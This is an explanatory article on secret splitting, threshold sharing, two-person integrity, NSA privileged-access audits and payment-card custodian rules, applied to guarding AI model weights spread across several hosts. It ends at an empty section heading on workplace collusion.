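# Disjoint custodians, separation of duties and multi-party key ceremonies as personnel safeguards for split secrets and model weights

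## What it means to split a secret among people

Secret splitting means dividing a secret among several people or organisations so that none of them can use it alone. The secret is usually a cryptographic key, a long number that a computer uses to encrypt data or sign messages. It can also be a vault combination or, in more recent proposals, the numbers that make up an AI model. Banks, armed forces, payment companies and the operators of the Internet's naming system all split secrets in some form. They also set rules for staff about who may hold which part, who may not be alone with it and who has to watch, because splitting a secret doesn't protect it if one person can get hold of enough of the parts.

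### Why owners split secrets

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with the problem of protecting a key from both loss and theft. A key kept in one well-guarded place, such as a safe or somebody's memory, is very secret, but one breakdown or sudden death destroys it. Keeping copies in several places protects against loss but makes theft easier, because a thief needs only one copy. Encrypting the key does not help, because the owner then has a second key to protect. The owner can instead split the key into five parts, any three of which can rebuild it. If fire destroys two parts and thieves read two of the remaining three, the owner can still rebuild the key but the thieves cannot.

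That argument is mostly about accidents. The argument about trust is a few years older and comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of its eight design principles is "separation of privilege", the idea that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than a mechanism that needs one. The owner can keep the two keys apart and make different people, programs or organisations responsible for them, and from then on "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to expose what they protect. The second key adds very little if the same person looks after both.

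An 1855 robbery shows how splitting a secret among people can fail. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at the US weapons laboratory Sandia, describes gold that travelled by rail from London to the port of Folkestone in safes with two locks and two different keys. According to the thief's later confession, a corrupt railway insider gave him a wax impression of one key, and he made an impression of the other himself because a careless employee in Folkestone had left the cupboard holding it unlocked.

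### Dual control, split knowledge, separation of duties, threshold sharing

These terms name different safeguards, although people often treat them as synonyms. An organisation can have one without the others.

Dual control means that nobody can carry out a certain action alone. A safe-deposit box, for example, opens only when the customer and the bank each turn a key. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, defines it in its *dual control* entry as two or more entities "operating in concert", with no single person able to use the protected material. The *dual authorization* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, also requires each person to be capable of noticing when the other does something wrong, so a colleague who turns the second key without understanding the procedure does not qualify. The military rule of two-person integrity forbids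 anyone ever to be alone with certain cipher keys.

NIST's *split knowledge* entry requires that the parts of a split key individually carry no knowledge of the original key. Giving two shop managers two digits each of a four-digit safe code doesn't meet this requirement, because either manager could find the other two digits in at most 100 guesses, while an outsider faces 10,000 possible codes. If the code is 7305, the owner could instead give one manager four random digits, say 4918, and the other 3497, chosen so that adding the two numbers digit by digit and dropping the carries gives 7305. Each number alone is four random digits, so either manager still faces all 10,000 codes.

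Separation of duties divides a sensitive task among roles that the same person may not combine, whether or not the task involves a secret. In the example in NIST's *SoD* entry, the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. The rule can be static, with a fixed list of conflicting roles, or dynamic, with a check at the moment of access that the second user is not the first. The difference matters for split secrets because a dynamic check stops one person from acting twice in the same operation, but not from copying one share on Monday and another on Thursday, in two separate operations that each pass the check.

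Threshold sharing divides a secret into n shares so that any t of them can reconstruct it and fewer than t reveal nothing (a "t of n" scheme). Shamir gave the example of a company whose cheques need the signatures of any three executives. Each executive carries a card with one share, and the signing machine accepts any three cards, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. Mechanical locks can enforce the same kind of rule, but the number required is impractical. A cabinet that opens only when at least six of eleven scientists are present needs a separate lock for every group of five, which that group cannot open. That takes 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

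### A secret in three shares

Shamir's method replaces the locks with a little algebra. A 2-of-3 scheme is small enough to do by hand.

In this example, all arithmetic wraps round at the prime number 11, as on a clock with eleven hours, so 9 + 4 = 2. The secret is 7. The owner draws a random number from 0 to 10, say 3, and uses it as the slope of a line that starts at the secret, q(x) = 7 + 3x. The shares are the values of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3.

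| Share | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 + 6 = 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 + 9 = 16 | 5 |

Any two holders can recover the line, because two points determine it. From share 1 to share 2, the value goes from 10 to 2, a step of −8, which is the same as 3 on this 11-hour clock. The holders subtract that step from the value of share 1 to get the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

Someone who holds only share 1 knows only that the secret plus the slope makes 10. If the secret is 0, the slope is 10. If the secret is 1, the slope is 9, and so on up to a secret of 10 and a slope of 0. Every possible secret goes with exactly one slope, and the owner picked the slope at random with each value equally likely, so the share does not make any secret more or less likely than before. A faster computer cannot change that. The wrap-around is necessary because in ordinary arithmetic, a holder whose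 share was 4 could rule out every secret above 4.

Higher thresholds use curves instead of lines. It takes t points to determine a polynomial of degree t − 1. With one point fewer, its value at zero, which is the secret, could still be anything.

### Devices and ceremonies

Most organisations keep an important key in a hardware security module (HSM) rather than on paper or an ordinary computer. NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* entry describes this as a physical device that safeguards keys and does the cryptographic processing. Staff use the device to sign or decrypt data, and the key does not leave it in readable form. The custodians, the people responsible for the parts, typically hold smart cards and PINs that unlock the device or load the key into it.

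A key ceremony is a witnessed session in which an organisation creates, uses, moves or destroys a key. The participants prove who they are, follow a written script and sign a log, usually on camera. The procedure is meant to let people who were not in the room check afterwards that nobody copied the key. The best-known public ceremonies are those for the key at the root of the Internet's domain name system.

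### Model weights as the secret

An AI model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which encode what it can do. In a study of how to protect weights from theft, RAND (2024) explained that they are a thief's most attractive target because training a leading model takes a great deal of data, computing power and expertise. The reported training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 was $78 million. A thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights.

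Weights also suit splitting better than an AI company's other secrets do, partly because no scheme can divide what a researcher remembers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can isolate as a discrete digital object, with research know-how, which exists in code, chat messages and people's memories.

Unlike a signing key, which can lie in a safe for months between ceremonies, a commercial model has to answer requests all day. If the organisations holding the shares put the weights back together to run the model, a thief again needs to steal only that one copy. So each host, meaning an organisation whose machines hold one weight share, has to compute on its share without seeing the full weights.

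The holders in the example above can calculate with the secret without anyone seeing it. If a calculation needs twice the secret, each holder doubles their own share, which turns 10, 2 and 5 into 9, 4 and 10 on the eleven-hour clock. The first two new shares lead back to 3, which is twice 7 on that clock. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) notes that Shamir's scheme handles such linear operations efficiently, and matrix multiplications make up most of the work in a language model. The non-linear steps in between need other techniques and more traffic between the hosts. *Federated Inference* (2026) describes the complete operation, in which the parties run a secret-shared model on a secret-shared input and produce a protected prediction.

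*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a way to share control of a model, in which its creator splits every parameter among several shareholders so that the model can run only if they all agree. At that time, even the best encrypted methods slowed a model down about a hundredfold. A simpler alternative, model splitting, gives each party a different subset of the parameters. Like the safe code cut in half, this lets each party read its own piece, and how hard it would be to reconstruct the rest has to be tested by experiment.

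All this assumes that the hosts do not collude. *FuseFSS* (2026), a method for running language models on secret-shared data, uses the common setting of "two non-colluding servers" and allows an adversary to corrupt at most one. The corruption is "semi-honest", meaning that the server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it sees. *FuseFSS* mainly protects the user's input and by default treats the weights as public, though it also works with secret-shared weights. The assumption is a reasonable premise for a proof, but whether two hosts are independent in practice depends on contracts, organisation charts and who has access to which systems.

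### Counting people

A threshold is the number of shares needed to recover a secret, which can differ from the number of people an attacker needs. Shamir used this difference deliberately. In one version of the cheque scheme, the company's president holds three shares and can sign alone. Careless staffing can produce the same result by accident.

The people who can reach a share include its named custodian, the administrator who could copy the disk, the person who runs the backups and anyone who can install software on the machine. The shares have *disjoint custodians* if no one can reach more than one share. The *smallest coalition* is the fewest people who together can reach t shares, the number needed to recover the secret. With disjoint custodians, it equals t. If some people can reach as many as m shares each, it can be as small as t/m, rounded up.

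Suppose three hosts, A, B and C, hold weight shares with a threshold of two, and each employs 40 people with access to its share. If the staffs are separate, none of the 120 people can rebuild the weights alone, and an attacker has to corrupt two people at different hosts. If A and B then hire the same technician to look after their storage, that technician can rebuild the weights alone, even though the mathematics of the scheme is unchanged and the other 120 people may be honest. Raising the threshold to three would mean that at least two people were needed again, the technician and someone at C, but an outage at any one host would then stop the model.

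The size of the smallest coalition is the number of people an attacker must corrupt. It does not measure how hard each person is to corrupt, whether through greed or threats. In the 1983 Brink's-Mat robbery near Heathrow, as Pedersen recounts, two guards each knew part of the vault's combination. An insider told the robbers which two, and the robbers threatened to burn them. Using separate staff would not have prevented that, but it forces an attacker to find and turn more people, which takes longer and leaves more chances for someone to raise the alarm.

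### Four ways for custodians to overlap

The technician's overlap is the easiest to see, because the same person already has access to two shares. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers Association complained of the same problem, reporting that attendants at safe-deposit vaults were often "handling both keys" (quoted in Pedersen).

A person with access to one share may also have had access to another earlier. If an engineer leaves host A in March, joins host B in April and still has a copy of A's share, today's staff lists show no overlap. The payment card rules in the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI Template for Report on Compliance* (2019) therefore bar anyone from taking on a share that, together with one they held before, would be enough to form the key. Shamir proposed issuing new shares of the same secret from a new random curve. In the small example, a new slope of 6 gives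 the shares 2, 8 and 3. Combining the first old share with the second new one then gives 1 instead of 7. Reissuing shares fails against someone who kept two old shares from the same issue, and for a large model it means replacing terabytes of data at every host.

Two custodians may also share a manager. If one person can give orders to both, or decide whether both keep their jobs, the second custodian is a weaker check than an independent one would be. Under the same PCI Security Standards Council template, custodians who could together form a key must not report directly to the same individual, except in organisations too small to manage it.

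The hardest overlap to find is a common supplier or tool. Two hosts with separate staff and management may still use the same remote-administration software or maintenance contractor. Someone at the supplier can then reach both shares without working for either host. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "least common mechanism" calls for minimizing what several users share and depend on, because every shared mechanism is a possible path for information between them. The cryptography can also introduce a common party. *FuseFSS* assumes a "dealer" who prepares random masks for the two servers in advance. The dealer would know the masks and, with the help of one server, could read the values they hide.

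Any plan to spread a frontier model's weights over several hosts raises two questions. The first is whether anyone can guarantee that the hosts have no overlap of these kinds, and keep guaranteeing it as people change jobs and suppliers merge. Formal policies for testing overlap exist, but a test is reliable only if the list of people it runs on is accurate. The second question is how much the guarantee would cost to operate, since each host needs its own administrators and night shift, and the one engineer who understands a fault at host A is not allowed to work on the same fault at host B.

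## Two-person integrity for military cipher keys and NSA administrators

The US armed forces usually keep a cipher key whole, but they don't let anyone be alone with the most sensitive keys, so that misusing one would take at least two people working together. This safeguard is simpler than threshold sharing, and outsiders can study it closely because the services publish their manuals and auditors have checked a similar rule at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency.

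### From delivery to destruction

Two-person integrity covers Top Secret keying material, which can be a paper tape or an electronic key in a fill device, a portable unit that carries keys to radios and other cipher equipment. The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017), which also binds the Marine Corps and Coast Guard, applies the rule from the moment a command receives the key until it destroys the key or passes it on. At least two authorised people must be present, each able to notice an incorrect procedure. Whenever they handle the key, they must keep it and each other in constant view.

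The account manager is responsible for all the command's keys. When a key arrives by courier, the manager or an alternate collects it with a second cleared person, and both are responsible for it until they have locked it away.

The lock on the safe takes two different combinations, A and B. Only the account manager and the alternates may know either one, and none of them may know both. No one person may change both combinations or test both after a change. A locksmith may prepare the lock, but someone authorised to know the combination has to choose and enter it. The command changes each combination at least every two years, after any repair, and normally whenever someone who knows it leaves.

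For emergencies, the command keeps a record of each combination, wrapped separately in aluminium foil, in another approved container. This is sensible because the absence of one holder could otherwise make the keys inaccessible, but it also puts combinations A and B in the same place. If one person can open that container, the foil won't stop them from reading both, though it may show afterwards that somebody looked.

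Once the holders of A and B have opened the safe, any cleared person with authorised access, such as a clerk, may take over as the second person. Two people then load the key into the cipher equipment. If someone could extract the key from the equipment, the equipment needs protection for as long as it holds the key. The U.S. Navy accepts a continuous watch by two people, a metal cage with two locks, two locks on the door of the room, locked bars across the equipment rack, or a video system that keeps the equipment in constant view. The alternatives to a two-person watch matter for a data centre, where the machines hold secrets day and night and keeping two guards at each rack would be very expensive.

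The U.S. Army's *Techniques for Communications Security* (2020) applies the same principle to transferring and destroying keys. Two people sign for a Top Secret key, and a destruction official and a witness must both stay until they have destroyed it.

Some rooms are also no-lone zones, where at least two cleared people must be present and in sight of each other whenever anyone is inside. The Navy requires this wherever staff produce keys. A 1997 U.S. Air Force instruction, *Communications Security (COMSEC) User Requirements*, explained that a no-lone zone requires two people in the common area, while two-person integrity requires two people who directly handle and safeguard the key. A colleague reading at the other end of the room would satisfy the no-lone rule but not two-person integrity.

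### Reporting a lapse

A person who is alone with a Top Secret key causes a security incident even if nobody copies anything. If one person learns both lock combinations outside an emergency, a Navy command has to change both, take an inventory and report a physical incident. The U.S. Army lists loss of two-person integrity as a reportable incident, along with tampering and loss of the key itself. The account manager files the report through a web portal on a classified network, and it goes up the chain of command, to local counterintelligence and to the authority in charge of the key. The Army's monitoring office notifies the NSA.

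That authority then judges how serious the lapse was. If there is substantial evidence that someone has compromised the key, it normally orders an early replacement. Units that cannot receive the new key lose contact with the network, so a commander may decide it is safer to keep using the old key for a while.

Reporting works only if someone notices the lapse and admits it. If one of the two people steps out for ten minutes, the two of them may be the only witnesses, and both have broken the rule.

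### Exemptions and staffing

The rule does not cover keys classified Secret or below unless a local commander decides otherwise. The U.S. Navy also exempts Marine tactical units, special warfare units, construction battalions and bomb disposal units, among others, but only during tactical exercises or operations in the field. Communications staff who deploy with an admiral away from headquarters are exempt too. Aircrews need no second person while loading keys inside the aircraft, and one crew member may carry a suitably locked box of keys to the flight line. Repair shops and laboratories are exempt when they handle no operational keys.

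Army commanders may modify the rule in combat zones, in areas of imminent danger and in tactical situations. In 1997 the U.S. Air Force did not require two-person handling in the field. It also granted waivers elsewhere, but reminded units that changing work schedules might make a waiver unnecessary. These exemptions make operational sense, but they weaken the rule in the places closest to the enemy.

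The manuals give no figure for the staff or money required, but the Army's provisions for shortages give some idea. An account should have three fully trained managers. If it doesn't, the commander may fill up to two of the alternates' posts with people who have the right clearance but have not finished the training. These alternates may serve only as the second person in Top Secret transactions and may not have log-in accounts on the key management system.

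This fits badly with the U.S. Army and Navy definition, which requires each of the two people to be able to detect an incorrect procedure. An untrained witness can probably see a colleague put a key in a pocket, but it is much less clear that the witness would recognise an unauthorised copy made with the proper equipment. An organisation that has trouble finding a third trained manager will have more trouble staffing a second position around the clock.

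The military rule mostly applies to one safe or one room at a time. It does not address whether somebody who holds combination A there also holds another key at a different command. One US rule for defence contractors covers multiple accounts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *COMSEC* (2022), a person may manage more than one key account, or serve as alternate for more than one, only with the approval of every central office of record concerned, meaning the government offices that set up and oversee the accounts. This is close to what several hosts with weight shares would need, because an outside body has to know about the overlap before it happens. But the rule allows overlap with permission, while disjoint custodians would require a ban.

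### The Walker ring

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling cipher keys to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. His jobs gave him access to the key lists, which contained the settings for the Navy's cipher machines, and he photographed them. The keys let the Soviets read encrypted messages they had intercepted.

Before Walker retired from the Navy in 1976, he recruited Jerry Whitworth, a friend and Navy radioman, who continued to supply keys from his own postings. Walker later recruited his brother Arthur, who worked for a defence contractor, and his son Michael, a sailor on the aircraft carrier *Nimitz*. He also approached his daughter Laura, who served in the Army, but she refused. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985, after his former wife Barbara reported him.

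Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger responded by appointing a commission under Richard Stilwell, a retired general, which reported in November 1985. It recommended fewer security clearances, more frequent reinvestigation of the people who held them, and limits on working alone with Top Secret material. The government also introduced a formal programme for access to cryptographic information. Under the current rules for contractors in the Code of Federal Regulations, employees need a specific reason for access, receive a security briefing and sign a certificate. Some may have to take a polygraph test.

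The Walker case probably led the services to extend and enforce two-person integrity for keys, but the manuals don't show that they wrote the rule because of him. The rule fits the case, since it prevents a custodian from being alone with the keys and a camera. But before 1985 the armed forces already used two-person control for nuclear weapons, and banks had used dual control for much longer. The services also justify the key rule in general terms. The U.S. Air Force argued that single-person access creates more opportunities to misuse or remove keys, and the U.S. Army points out that foreign intelligence services treat Top Secret keys as a high-priority target. Neither service mentions Walker in its explanation.

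### When the first person recruits the second

The Walker ring shows that a spy with access can find another cleared specialist and recruit him. Walker could have tried the same with whoever shared his watch. The ring is not an example of two spies defeating a two-person rule, because Whitworth succeeded Walker as a source of keys and was not the second person at the same safe.

If he had succeeded, two-person integrity would not have protected the key. One man could have photographed it while both stayed in constant view of it and each other. Every log entry would have carried two genuine signatures, and an inspector would have found full compliance.

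Suppose, for illustration, that one custodian in a thousand is willing to sell keys. If the two members of a pair are independent of each other, both are willing in about one pair in a million. Now suppose that a corrupt custodian succeeds in recruiting an honest partner one time in ten. About one pair in 500 contains a corrupt member, so about one pair in 5,000 ends up entirely corrupt. Recruitment therefore makes entirely corrupt pairs about 200 times as common, even though the rule and the number of people are the same.

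The manuals do little to keep the two people independent. The U.S. Navy article on two-person integrity requires both people to be authorised and competent, but has no rule about friends, relatives or people who share a superior. In the Army, the commander who appoints the account manager can also assign the second person. The payment card rule against a common manager is stricter. For weight shares, the second custodian should therefore be someone the first did not choose and does not work beside.

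Walker's need to recruit more people did not expose him quickly. His daughter turned him down and his former wife eventually went to the FBI, but both women had known about the spying for years before his arrest.

### System administrators after 2013

In 2013 Edward Snowden, who had worked as a contract system administrator for the NSA, gave journalists a large collection of its secret documents. Unlike the custodians of a safe, system administrators maintain the computers that store the secrets, and their privileges may let them copy large amounts of material without anyone else in the room.

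Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, told a House committee that June that the agency was looking for ways to supervise its administrators more closely. According to Simeone, in *NSA Chief*, about 1,000 of them had access to Top Secret information. Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* gave the same number, but only for contract staff. It listed a two-man rule and more automation of the administrators' work among the proposals under consideration.

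Accounts differ on how quickly the proposal became a rule. Defense Daily's *Gen. Alexander Vows New Security Measures In Wake Of Snowden Affair* reported from a conference that summer that the agency was considering two-person authentication for moving documents and a cut in the number of staff allowed to use thumb drives. According to a summary on the Linux news site LXer, Alexander announced that the rule was already in force and that an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present. He added that the NSA had some 15,000 sites to fix and that this would take time.

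### The Inspector General's audit of 2016

Congress wanted to know whether the NSA had closed the gaps that Snowden used, so the Department of Defense Inspector General produced *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The report was secret until June 2017, when the department released a redacted version in response to a Freedom of Information Act request (Government Executive, 2017).

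According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, a contractor in Hawaii took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. The NSA responded with 40 security measures under the name "Secure-the-Net", and its director wanted them all finished by June 2015. That month, the agency told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

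From January to July 2016, the auditors examined seven of the 40 measures, chosen because they thought these carried the highest risk. All seven concerned privileged access, the extra powers that administrators have over a system. The auditors visited four sites: the NSA's headquarters, its centre in Texas, its Utah data centre, and a laboratory at North Carolina State University where the agency was a tenant. There they interviewed managers, read procedures and logs, and tried to get into server racks.

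| Measure | Finding in 2016 |
|---|---|
| New model with tiers of administrator access | Effective |
| Count of administrators and removal of unneeded access | Effective |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly in place |
| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly in place; some high-risk users not covered |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effective |
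| Fewer privileged users | Not achieved; the number rose |
| Fewer staff with authority to transfer data on removable media | Not achieved; the number rose |

The NSA had made progress on two-person access, and staff followed consistent processes for authorising people to enter the data centres. However, the Department of Defense Inspector General found server racks and other sensitive equipment unlocked inside the rooms in Texas, in Utah and at the university laboratory. The agency had no guidance on key management for two-person access and did not supervise people and equipment inside the rooms closely enough.

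Unlocked racks undermine the two-person rule at the door, because two people can enter together and then work in different aisles, where one of them can reach a machine unobserved. Locked bars or cages of the kind the Navy accepts would help, as would a reliable record of who opened which rack, if somebody reads it. A 2025 audit of Swiss internet voting also relied on access logs, and found one name in them. None of these measures restrains an administrator who logs in from another building, so the weak results for monitoring and authentication matter as much as the racks. An ordinary second login step confirms who the administrator is but doesn't involve a second person.

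The findings on staff lists are a bigger problem for proving that custodians are disjoint, since the proof needs an accurate list. Before the campaign, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access. Officials had used a manually kept spreadsheet, which they no longer had when the auditors asked for it. The list of staff authorized to transfer data had become corrupted in the months before the breach.

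In 2013 the NSA withdrew privileged access from a group of users and required them to reapply with a justification. The result was the agency's first usable count of privileged users, but the agency treated it as a reduction. The number of privileged users then grew.

The auditors blamed the lack of a strategy. The NSA had no agreed way to tell whether a measure was complete, and in some cases it wrote its internal report after declaring the work done. It did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, nearly three years after the campaign began.

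The auditors looked for problems where they expected the most risk, and they did not choose the four sites as a statistical sample. Finding unlocked racks at three of them therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of the agency's sites had them. The redactions hide the numbers of privileged users, so readers can't tell whether the increase was small or large.

The NSA agreed with all the recommendations but disputed the audit's tone. In its written reply, it called its progress after the leak "a good news story" and argued that it used several layers of safeguards because no single measure can eliminate the danger from insiders. It also said that it had acted tactically because of the urgency and that the June 2015 deadline had not been feasible. The Department of Defense Inspector General accepted that the situation had been fluid but kept the criticism. It asked for further comments, partly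 because the agency's plan for stronger authentication still left out some system and network administrators. When the audit became public, an NSA spokesperson said the agency had never stopped looking for ways to strengthen its controls, Federal Times reported.

### Later audits and the cost

The Department of Defense Inspector General published a follow-up, *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017), that December. Its findings are almost entirely redacted, so readers cannot tell whether two-person access had improved. In a less heavily redacted reply, the NSA accepted that it had lacked a prioritised strategy, had not fully carried out its plans, had insufficient internal controls and had not set up an adequate system of physical inspections. The agency expected to finish its security improvements by the third quarter of the 2018 fiscal year.

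Censors removed from the same reply the amount that the NSA spent on these measures between the 2014 and 2017 fiscal years. According to the remaining text, the agency had moved significant numbers of people and amounts of money to the work, relied on many highly skilled government employees, and expected to need long-term investment in staff to run the controls. The agency also reorganised in August 2016, partly to put all its networks under one directorate. Central management probably makes controls easier to enforce, but it also gives separate systems a common superior, which is one of the overlaps that weight-share hosts would have to avoid.

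In July 2018, the NSA's own inspector general found that the agency had still not implemented its plans for multi-person access controls over data centres and equipment rooms, according to a Daily Beast article reposted on the Interesting People mailing list. In its response, the NSA (2018) again agreed with every recommendation. A year later, Defense One (2019) reported that the inspector general had found data centres and equipment rooms still without proper two-person access controls, six years after Alexander first raised the idea in Congress.

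## Payment card keys: rules on who may hold which component

The payment card industry is more careful than the armed forces about which people may form a pair. Its rules cover the keys that encrypt PINs. When a customer types a PIN at a cash machine or shop terminal, the device encrypts it. Hardware security modules (HSMs) at the companies along the route to the bank that issued the card then decrypt the PIN and encrypt it again under another key. Someone who had one of those keys and could copy the traffic could read every PIN encrypted with it.

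Companies can send each other most keys encrypted under another key, but two companies that have never exchanged a key have nothing to encrypt the first one with. They can use public-key cryptography or the older method of having people carry the key in parts. The master key that protects a company's other keys in storage poses the same problem, because no higher key exists to encrypt it.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI PIN Security Requirements and Testing Procedures* (2021) allows a key to be split into either full-length components or shares from a recognised threshold scheme such as Shamir's. Each full-length component is as long as the key, and the HSM needs all of them to reconstruct the key. The card brands run the compliance programmes and decide what happens to a company that breaks the rules.

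### One key from the printer to the safe

Suppose a bank creates a key to share with a processor, a company that handles card transactions, and splits the key into two components. An HSM generates the key from random numbers. At least two people run the session, and no single person may ever be able to learn any part of the key or all of its components.

If the bank prints the components, the printer must have no network connection and no other use. Each component is printed inside a blind mailer (an envelope that hides its contents) or goes straight into a tamper-evident package, and only its own custodian may see it. The room needs solid walls and a door that lets people in only in pairs. An alarm must sound when anyone is alone inside for more than 30 seconds, which automates the military no-lone zone.

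Cameras record the room without a view of the keypads, and the bank keeps the images for at least 45 days. Nobody who can enter the room may have access to the place where the bank stores the recordings. The assessor compares the two access lists to make sure no name appears on both. This tests for disjoint sets of people, here those who handle keys and those who could erase the evidence.

The custodians then send the two components by different courier firms. They may not use one firm on two days, because its staff could handle both packages. They send each package's serial number separately, and the receiving custodian checks it and looks for tampering. If somebody has opened a package and one person could know the key, the companies must destroy and replace the components and every key they encrypted under that key. Custodians may not e-mail a component, even if encrypted, unless a secure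 device encrypted it. One reason is that support staff can recover messages from a company's mail system.

At the processor, the custodians typically enter their components into an HSM in turn, and the device combines them internally. Any copy of the working key outside the device must be split into parts or encrypted under a key at least as strong. The custodians lock up their components in case someone has to load the key again, perhaps years later, when some custodians will have changed jobs.

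### Limits on what one person or one team may hold

The PCI Security Standards Council aims to make theft impossible "without collusion between at least two trusted individuals". The minimum is two people, however many shares are needed to reconstruct the key. Under rule 21-2.4, as reproduced by the compliance site Securitm, one custodian of a 3-of-5 key may have access to two shares, because a second person with another share is still needed. A company can therefore comply with the rule even if two people are enough to reconstruct a key that requires three shares.

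The same rule bars anyone from combining a present share with a past one. A person who has held share A of a 2-of-3 key may never hold B or C. With a 3-of-5 key, a person may learn two of the five shares but not a third.

Rule 25-1.4 is the rule against custodians reporting to the same manager. According to the text on Securitm, its purpose is to keep custodians free from "undue influence". It also prohibits a manager and their direct reports from together holding enough shares to form the key, so a manager with one share of a 2-of-3 key cannot have a direct report who holds another.

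These limits determine how large an organisation has to be. With a threshold of t, each manager's team can hold at most t − 1 shares, so n shares need at least n/(t − 1) separate managers, rounded up. A 3-of-5 key needs three managers, and so does a 2-of-3 key.

An organisation too small for this may use procedures instead, though the rule sets no headcount for "too small". Custodians still must not report to each other, so a manager and someone who reports to them cannot both hold components. Custodians are trained not to share components with their manager and to report violations, and they sign an agreement confirming the requirement. One manager can still pressure enough custodians to form the key, and the only protection is that one of them refuses.

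### A 3-of-5 key and two staff changes

A hypothetical company splits a key into five shares, any three of which can reconstruct it. It has trained eight employees as custodians, drawn from three teams with different managers. The managers hold no shares, and no team may hold more than two.

| Team | Trained staff at the start | Shares at the start | After Gus resigns | After Ben moves to Security |
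|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Ana, Ben, Carl | 1 (Ana), 2 (Ben) | 1 (Ana), 2 (Ben) | 1 (Ana), 2 (Carl) |
| Security | Dora, Emil, Fay | 3 (Dora), 4 (Emil) | 3 (Dora), 4 (Emil) | 3 (Dora), 4 (Emil) |
| Finance | Gus, Hana | 5 (Gus) | 5 (Hana) | 5 (Hana) |

Carl, Fay and Hana start without a share and form the reserve. When Gus resigns, only one of the seven remaining trained people, Hana, can take over share 5. Carl cannot take it because Operations would then hold three shares, and Fay cannot because Security would. The same limit rules out Ana, Ben, Dora and Emil, although the limit on individuals would allow each of them a second share.

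Some months later Ben transfers to Security and keeps his share. Security now has shares 2, 3 and 4, so a routine personnel decision has broken the rule even though no share changed hands. Ben has to give up share 2, and nobody in Security can take it. Ana or Hana could take it as a second share, but that would reduce the smallest coalition from three people to two. The company chooses Carl because he is the only eligible person without a share.

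The organisation chart now complies with the rules again. But Ben may have kept a copy of share 2, and he works beside the holders of shares 3 and 4. The rules count past knowledge against each custodian separately, while the limit on teams refers to components "collectively held". A literal reading therefore allows this arrangement, even though three people under one manager may be able to rebuild the key. A careful company would issue new shares, or replace the key, whenever a custodian changes teams.

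If Hana leaves as well, nobody can take share 5. Six trained people remain, but their two teams can hold only four shares between them. The company must train someone under a third manager or split the key differently.

With a threshold of two, a former custodian can return only to the share they held before, so a company can run out of new custodians quickly. If the same eight employees looked after a 2-of-3 key, three would hold shares at first and each replacement would come from the other five. At one replacement a year, no new custodians would be left after five years. The reporting-line rule could exhaust the pool sooner.

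### What an assessor can check

An assessor tests the reporting-line rule by comparing the list of custodians with the organisation chart and checking whether anyone has previously held another share of the same key. The assessor checks access by reading procedures and logs. For transport and key generation, the assessor also conducts interviews, examines records of past transfers and watches the process, sometimes in a demonstration.

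The PCI Security Standards Council's reporting template requires assessors to describe what they saw and forbids them to copy answers from an earlier assessment. It also allows the result "not tested", because a company may ask for an assessment of only some requirements. The card brands and the banks that sponsor the company then decide whether to accept the partial assessment. Where a supplier does the work, the assessor can rely on the contract and the supplier's own attestation of compliance, so it is possible that nobody compares the supplier's staff with the client's.

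These assessments take place every two years, so a transfer like Ben's could go unnoticed for most of that time unless the personnel department has a list of the custodians and somebody checks each transfer against it.

The latest version of the PIN standard is 3.1, from March 2021. *PCI KMO v1.0* (2026), by the German assessment firm usd, reported that the PCI Security Standards Council had published the first version of a separate standard, Key Management Operations, in September 2026. Companies cannot yet obtain certification under the new standard, and usd says it does not replace the PIN standard. The Council's *Read Me First* (2025), a set of slides on the draft, described replacement as the eventual aim, after an overlap of probably at least a year. The two accounts can both be right, since nothing has replaced the PIN rules so far.

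The Council designed the first version to include the PIN standard's key management requirements, so the custodian rules will probably remain in some form. The slides also included a proposal for full assessments every three years instead of two, with a lighter check each year. An annual check might be an improvement for tracking staff changes, if it covers the custodian list.

### Friends, other employers and contractors

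The rule covers only undue influence from a shared direct manager, not from a spouse, a close friend or a creditor. Two custodians with different managers comply even if both managers report to the same director. A shared superior is hard to avoid within one company, because everyone ultimately reports to the same chief executive.

Separate companies do not have that problem, but they are harder to check. In the example of the bank and the processor, both have custodians for the same key. Suppose the custodian of component 1 leaves the bank, joins the processor and receives component 2. The past-knowledge rule forbids this, since its wording does not limit it to one employer. But the processor's assessor looks at the processor's records, which would show the earlier custodian job only if the processor had asked about it. Hosts with weight shares would face the same difficulty whenever an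 engineer moved from one to another.

Contractors can create an overlap without anyone changing jobs. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI PTS PIN Security Requirements FAQs* (2021) allow a bank to use HSMs that a cloud provider hosts in another company's data centre. The data centre's staff must not have any login rights to the devices. Either the provider's staff or authorised data-centre staff control the cabinets in pairs. If data-centre staff do this, the provider must approve each visit for a set time, verify the visitors' identities and monitor what they do. Cameras must send their images to a server at a different site.

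These conditions limit what a technician can do at one cabinet. They do not stop two companies that hold parts of the same key from renting space in the same data centre, where the same technicians may have access to both cabinets.

### Evidence on collusion from workplace fraud

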